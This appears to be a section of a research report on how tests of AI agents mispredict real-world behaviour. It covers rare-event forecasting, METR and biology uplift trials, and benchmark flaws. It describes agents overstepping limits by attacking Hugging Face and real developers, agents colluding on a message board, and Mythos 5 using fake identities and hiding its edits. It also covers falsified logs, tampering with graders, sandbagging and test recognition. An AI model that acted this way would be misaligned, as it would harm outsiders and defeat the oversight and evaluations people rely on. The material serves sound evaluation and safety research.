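A tester who watched 20 runs would almost certainly not see the behaviour, and probably wouldn't see it in one full pass through ExploitGym either. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need about 30,000 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, so those runs would cost roughly $1 million, and a person or a model would still have to read the records.

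A behaviour that is rare in agents working alone can become common when agents communicate. Among 20,000 isolated agents, two on average would attack the company. But if one of them posts its method where 1,200 others can read it, and 90% of those copy it, more than 1,000 agents will take part.

In July 2026, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined the attack as it grew. They were not a random sample, since each had already strayed far enough from its task to find the board. Even so, no test of isolated agents could have measured how readily they would follow one another.

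### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Running tens of thousands of tests before every release is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed largely at Anthropic. It starts from each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a safe answer when tested may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

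The tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand queries from the same source as the queries expected in real use, and estimates the elicitation probability of each. Most of these probabilities will be tiny, and the forecast uses only the ten highest because the riskiest queries cause most of the failures.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows a power law:

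−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting the ten riskiest queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the power law holds, every further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another quarter:

| Number of queries (*n*) | −log *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one in *n* |
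|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The tester has measured only the first two rows but can forecast the others. To estimate the chance of at least one bad response in real use, the tester combines the forecast probabilities:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

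They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, varying the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant it was. The forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by an average of five percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with tools and several days to work may behave very differently from a model answering multiple-choice questions.

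### Why communicating agents break the forecast

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. An agent that reads a message board full of exploits and requests for help has different input from one that sees only its task. Its chance of joining an attack might be 90% instead of 0.01%, and no sample of isolated agents would be enough to estimate that. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts between testing and use, and they list them as future work.

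The formula for combining probabilities also assumes that the responses are independent. In July they were not, because a single success led hundreds of agents to change what they were doing.

The method could still help predict how such an incident begins. An agent that leaves the first message has nobody to copy, so a tester could estimate how often isolated agents try to contact others. The forecast can't cover how many agents will reply or what they will do together. The method also requires testers to define the unwanted behaviour in advance, and few would have thought to look for an attack on one company to learn how another company marks a test.

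*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate elicitation probabilities more accurately, which could improve the inputs to the forecast. More accurate estimates don't help if the probabilities change once the agents are in contact.

A tester could instead treat a whole group of agents as one run and repeat that run with new groups. The groups would be independent of one another, even though the agents within each group would not be. But then all the agents launched in July would count as roughly one observation. At $35 per agent, a hundred groups of 20,000 would cost about $70 million.

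### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, who evaluates AI agents for a living, has written that she began the investigation with several wrong ideas about the incident. She knew more than one model was involved, but she assumed a few agents had escaped separately or one agent had launched some helpers. She had heard that agents left notes for each other and thought this might be a garbled description of something routine. She did not expect 1,200 separate agents or tens of thousands of messages.

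She had also wrongly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about that program. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI was not running such a check, which would mean the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

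Cotra was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, sometimes after others had pressured them, and that they worked hard to falsify the records of what they had done. She had not seen agents attempt such falsification in a sophisticated way before. About 7% of the records the investigators studied contained small experiments with it. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scoring program and rarely discussed hiding anything from people.

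Her account is evidence about experts' expectations, not the accuracy of a test score. Still, it matters that a specialist who knew the outline of the incident underestimated it so badly. The findings also have limits. The investigators used Sol to analyse most of their about 1,300 very long records, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making errors and suspect that it described the agents too favourably. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report.

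### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and the agents lacked the instructions and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agent.

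The absence of those filters doesn't explain why the tests failed to predict the incident, because the published ExploitGym test and Sol's main cyber tests also ran without them. A behaviour that becomes a hundred times rarer can still be likely to occur over many runs. If the rate falls from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 20,000 runs is still 86%.

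OpenAI also describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks. This fits the evidence about motives and counts against the idea that the agents had a separate plan to harm Hugging Face. But they were instructed to use only the assigned flaw, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Pursuing a high score by forbidden means is different from doing the assigned task, and an agent that sacrificed its own score was not even pursuing a high score. The explanation also addresses only why the agents attacked, not whether a test of single agents could have shown what a group could do.

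A more serious objection is that a benchmark with only solvable tasks might not have led to an attack. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that combined such tasks with persistent models and messages from other agents.

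This limits how far the result generalizes, but real work also includes impossible tasks. The agents that left notes in May had ordinary assignments that required files they could not reach, and OpenAI had not intended those tasks to be impossible. The company says it is hard to guarantee that every task in a large training run can be solved. Also in July, another company's model attacked a real software project during a British government evaluation.

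The strongest reason to doubt that published tests underestimated the main model is that the system card rates Sol and two smaller models, not the internal prototype that about 95% of the agents involved ran. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. A month after the break-in, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated that Sol was High and not Critical, and the incident doesn't contradict that rating. About 5% of the agents ran Sol, and in the best-documented case of one running code on Hugging Face's servers, it used another agent's exploit.

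The incident is therefore not a case of a model scoring low on a test and then doing better in the real world. To find out whether ExploitGym underestimates the prototype, someone would have to run the prototype alone on the solvable tasks under the original two-hour limit, then repeat the test with more time and other agents to talk to. OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July.

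## The UK institute's July 2026 incident: actions against real people that no task asked for

Two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute also attacked outsiders. The institute had asked them to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Some used the test's internet connection to target real people, and one tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code.

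### What the agents did

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it ran seven models, with open internet access and without the developers' cyber filters, or classifiers. It counted 19 actions outside the test's limits:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
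| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the target may later install. It submitted a code change containing the attack to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then created several false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

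The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents. AISI staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The runs were therefore not independent, so Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43 (21%) is only a rough estimate of the rate in new runs.

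AISI says the agents acted this way because they were trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The standard prompt told them not to give up if their first approach failed. In the most serious run, the agent's notes listed forbidden targets, but these were all parts of the test network. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, needed this instruction.

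### What earlier assessments had said

In November 2025, AISI tested three Anthropic models for misconduct in simulated scenarios. It described such tests as being at an early stage and much harder than tests of capability. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models in April 2026 and found no confirmed sabotage of AI safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). That result provides little evidence about the July incident, because Mythos 5 came out in June, after those tests, and sabotaging an employer's research is different from deceiving a stranger.

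Other warnings came four days before the unsanctioned activity in AISI's own test began. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and AISI reported the cheating in its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its earlier system cards had already described both alignment problems involved. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the outcome unsurprising given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. AISI said it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour.

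None of these assessments included an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders, so there is no forecast to compare with 21%. AISI misjudged the risk of open internet access, which it had considered acceptable with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

Seeing an unsanctioned action would not have required a larger sample under the old conditions. If each run has a 21% chance of some unsanctioned action, ten independent runs have about a 90% chance of showing at least one. The supply-chain attack was rarer, happening in one of 43 runs. At that rate, there is about an 80% chance that it would not occur in ten runs.

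### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. During the incident, the model had called the people it targeted "personas". The researchers went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and replaced the misleading words in the compaction summary of its work so far with neutral ones.

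They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some said that the agent was on the live public internet or that the attack would affect real people, and one said that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets. For each version of the summary, they did two things:

1. They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another AI model made up the results of its commands. Nothing reached the real internet.
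2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not, but its conduct did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as completed actions. The model's false statements about its target therefore can't fully explain the attack, because it continued even after they were corrected.

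A direct order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% is still a high rate for ignoring a plain prohibition, and with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did remained clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

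Assessing Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have made it look much safer than it was, because a model can give the right answer about an attack and still carry it out.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human developers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was fake, and these arguments became more frequent as the attack went on. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this.

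### A hundred simulated challenges

The replay covers one incident, so AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, the agent began with a summary of failed attempts, had a target within the rules and appeared to have internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model reached the last stage of a supply-chain attack, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

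| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
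| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as the checks that keep automated programs from opening accounts. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past them. Opus 4.8's zero is probably too low as well, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

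The simulation gave much higher rates than the original test, where Mythos 5 took any unsanctioned action in 21% of runs and Sol in 3%. One likely reason is that the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour and started every agent after a string of failures. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for forecasting how often agents will attack strangers in ordinary work.

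A clearer rule reduced attacks in an earlier version of the test. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on those scenarios. The scaffold always sent the same automatic reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. AISI's scaffold sends that reply by default in ordinary capability tests. The reply is harmless when an agent asks which file to open, but an agent that asks whether it may attack someone can take it as permission.

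### Better conduct or better recognition

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day AISI published its study. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each wrote its own report. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

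Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why Anthropic's newer models did better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognized the test.

AISI says it can't confidently credit better training. The newer Claude models' written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

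Test recognition alone could explain Mythos 5.1's overall attack rate of 0.3% only if the model suspected a test in more than 99% of runs. This rough calculation assumes that the model had not improved at all, so that it would attack in 60% of runs when it did not suspect a test and never when it did. For Opus 5, which had an overall rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about 98%.

Models could recognize tests that completely, particularly if they don't always write down their suspicions. But some real improvement combined with some recognition seems more likely than recognition alone. Even then, readers can't tell from the table how large the improvement is. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 95% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, it would misbehave in about 7% of the remaining runs, roughly twenty times its score.

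### Bias in either direction

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better or worse, depending on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. It may behave better than usual if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks that its targets are simulated and that attacking them would do no harm.

Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, *a* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The test then measures

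*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

The figures below are invented, and they assume that the model never has such suspicions in real use:

| What the model suspects in 90% of test runs | Misconduct when it suspects this | Misconduct when it doesn't | Test result | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is judging its conduct | 0% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Its targets are simulated | 60% | 10% | 55% | 10% |

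GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high for the second reason. Astra correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. AISI could not tell how much this had affected Astra's behaviour, so it left Astra out of the main replay results.

However, a model's mention of a simulation is not always a reason to dismiss its attack. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing its target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed such suspicions in the company's internal use. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones will treat them as it would in a simulation, so the last column of the table can be too low. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

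Testers can't solve the problem just by discarding runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. A model may suspect one without writing it down, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as being easier or shorter.

In a capability test, the corresponding danger is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which can only lower the score. A model that could solve 80 tasks out of 100 but deliberately fails a quarter of those would score 60%. Extra attempts and a larger token budget would not help much, because they only make up for bad luck and lack of time. The July agents showed no sign of sandbagging and went to great lengths to succeed.

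### Open internet, fake internet or none

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the classifiers, and both choices were meant to measure the most a model can do. AISI accepts that these choices partly enabled the incident, and it stresses that the public can't use the models in that configuration. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that outside tests, too, invited users get Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

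After the incident, AISI announced several changes:

- Testers must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
- Its cyber ranges will get detailed controls over which outside services an agent can reach.
- Monitoring will run during an evaluation and be able to block actions outside its limits.
- Staff will check that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route.

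AISI also began searching its records for incidents it had missed, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

AISI says it wants to keep these tests realistic, but its incident report gives no estimate of how much the new controls will lower scores. The drop probably depends on the task. An agent exploiting a flaw in files it already has may need little from outside, while one attacking a company may depend on passwords that staff have leaked online or on a security fix published that morning. Limited access to approved download sites would let agents get their tools again, but not that information.

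If the new monitoring stops an agent at its first forbidden step, testers learn how often agents take that step, but not whether they would have turned back or gone on to create false identities.

AISI used a simulated internet for its replays because it lets testers watch the whole sequence safely, but such a simulation is hard to make convincing. Souly and colleagues used a model to simulate the internet, gave it tools for producing details it tended to get wrong, and let it rewind to correct its mistakes. In the later study, Astra still usually concluded that the results were fabricated.

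Assessors who cut off an agent's internet access may make it look less capable, and those who simulate the internet may change its behaviour. An open connection avoids both errors but puts strangers at risk. AISI can measure part of the effect of restricting access by running the same model on the same solvable tasks, both with approved download sites and with no connection. Measuring the rest would require the open access that caused the incident.

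## Cases where controlled tests promised more than agents delivered

Agents often do worse in real work than their test scores suggest. Much of the evidence for this comes from planned experiments, some of them randomized, whose organizers did not know what they would find. In that respect, it is better than the evidence from break-ins.

### Developers who took longer with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers work faster on open-source software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools slowed the programmers down.

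The programmers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. They defined each task before the flip, so they could not appear faster with AI by splitting one job into several. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

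| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The programmers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The programmers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the effect may have been slight. But the programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

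METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down, but an earlier study cited by Becker and colleagues found a 56% speedup. Participants in that study only had to write a very basic web server that passed some automatic tests. Models' training data probably included many such programs, and writing one doesn't require knowing a project's history. The projects in METR's trial, by contrast, averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, so a newcomer to the same project might have benefited from it.

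METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

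Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time for seven of them by 10% and for the other three by 80%, which saves 31% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early-2025 tools, not current ones.

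Survey respondents report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would show well enough.

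METR suspects that even the lower estimates may be too high, partly because the programmers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. It looked closely at seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Written tests and laboratory work

A trial in biology also found a smaller benefit than written tests had suggested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading language models. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

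Models were already outscoring experts on written biology benchmarks. Novices also gain more from models on tests done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

So few people finished the laboratory tasks that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from using models. Participants with models tended to get further, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, so it is only indirect evidence about agents working alone.

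### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as correct if it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. The repairs came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests.

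Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

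The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human repairs. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose by about 10 points a year more than acceptance rates, but the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

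Some of the rejected code failed to solve the problem or broke something else, while some was only untidy. METR does not treat the rejections as proof that the models could not do better, because each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. A human programmer would normally revise the code and resubmit it. For example, if maintainers accepted half of an agent's repairs at first, and the agent could fix half of the rest after reading their comments, the final acceptance rate would be 75%.

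Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this problem in a small sample of failed repairs and found it in only 1 of 27 tasks. On the projects METR studied, the tests accepted bad repairs much more often than they rejected good ones.

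### Six days of AI research

No automatic test can grade original research, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data.

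The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit and open internet access. The reviewers scored the two papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference and firmly rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Agents had already beaten human experts on research tasks that are scored automatically, such as making a small language model train faster. The agents in this study also did the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The expert collaborators had underestimated them. Before the study, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

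The reviewers instead faulted the agents' judgement. The agents relied on artificial or hand-picked data, drew conclusions their evidence did not support, and wrote papers even specialists struggled to follow. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "proof by example".

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents made poor use of the time they had:

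- Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.
- The other had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.
- AI reviewers inside the scaffold never once recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

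The human reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. Kirgis and colleagues therefore expect that extra days would have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by giving an agent several weeks. The original researchers had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Reasoning did help, as the agents produced much worse papers in trial runs with the model's reasoning mode switched off.

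Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had many of the same faults, so the first scaffold is less likely to have caused them. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began scaling up a promising method only after spending most of the money, so a larger token budget might have improved at least that paper.

The study also used a small sample of two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design. They also could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited. OpenAI has since replaced Sol with stronger models.

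### The app that Apple accepted

The same group had better results with the iPhone app, even though that agent ran an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kapoor and colleagues report that building the app and submitting it to Apple took about 45 minutes and $25. Almost all of the remaining cost came from checking for Apple's decision over the next ten days. Partway through, the agent changed how it checked without being asked, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

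The two results may differ because publishing an app is a more clearly defined task than doing research. Publishing one involves many tedious steps, but Apple specifies most of them, and an agent can tell when it has finished one. A researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and when to abandon an idea.

The two tasks also had very different standards. The app was a simple breathing exercise, and Apple accepted it even though its sound switch did nothing and its picture in the App Store had obvious formatting errors. The outcomes might have been different with a stricter app reviewer, or if the research papers had gone to a less demanding venue than a leading conference.

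Other long experiments have produced working results of uneven quality. Kapoor and colleagues describe hundreds of agents that spent a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for public use. In another experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented information and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but journalists could still talk it into giving everything away.

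### Why a score can be too high

A benchmark can greatly inflate an agent's score if it includes only tasks that a computer can mark. Suppose 40% of the tasks in a job have a clear right answer, and an agent succeeds at 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The agent will score 90% on a benchmark built from the first group, but it can do only 48% of the job (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%).

Training for such tests can widen the gap. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical multiple-choice questions. A model that always guesses will score better than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

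Leaked answers raise scores more directly. An agent that can solve half of a benchmark's 100 tasks will score about 60 if it has already seen the answers to 20 of them. An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test.

Cyber ranges such as "The Last Ones" and "Zero Energy" have a further upward bias, because nobody defends them. Even a small risk of being caught at each step would add up over the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". The table starts from the 30% success rate that Claude Mythos Preview achieved there without defenders, and the detection rates are invented:

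| Chance of being caught at each step | Chance of avoiding capture for 32 steps | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 2% | 52% | 16% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent doesn't try to hide. A careful agent might do better, and one that tries hundreds of commands at each step might do worse. Defenders could therefore reduce the benefit of a larger token budget, since agents use much of it for trial and error.

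The quality of the defence matters too. The Pentagon's red teams struggled against well-trained defenders, but a team testing one weapon system went unnoticed for weeks. Adding defenders to a cyber range makes it more realistic only if they are about as alert as the staff of the companies it represents.

### Errors that the logs reveal

Evaluators can find some of these problems by reading the record of what an agent did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from several research groups and found errors in both directions:

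| Problem | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Too high | Agents found the flags for hacking puzzles in online blogs |
| Shortcuts | Too high | Agents looked up a later version of the code they had to repair |
| Tampering | Too high | Agents changed the marking program so that it reported success |
| Missing tools | Too low | Supplying them often raised performance by more than 10% |
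| Faulty marking | Too low | A bug lowered one result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |
| Strict marking | Too low | Overly narrow limits lowered one result for Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% |
| Refusals | Too low | The test counted an agent that declined a task as unable to do it |

These examples don't show which kind of error is more common, because Kirgis and colleagues catalogued problems rather than measuring how often they occur in a random sample of tests.

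A single benchmark can also both understate and overstate how well agents perform. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the leading agents' results on this measure by nearly 50%. But the researchers also found failures in the logs that could be disastrous with real customers. The score did not separate these from harmless failures, because an agent that deletes a customer's records gets the same failing mark as one that makes a small error.

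### How much freedom users give agents

Agents can also achieve less in practice because people don't ask them to do everything they are capable of. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls this a "deployment overhang". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But in Claude Code, Claude worked for more than 42 minutes before stopping or handing control back to the user in only about one turn in a thousand.

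METR's five hours is how long a person would need for a task, whereas the 42 minutes is how long Claude worked. An agent seven times as fast as a person could finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that users are holding Claude back.

Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also released stronger models in those months, which probably explains part of the improvement.

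New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% as they gain experience. A test that matches how people use agents today could therefore soon be out of date, even if the models stay the same.

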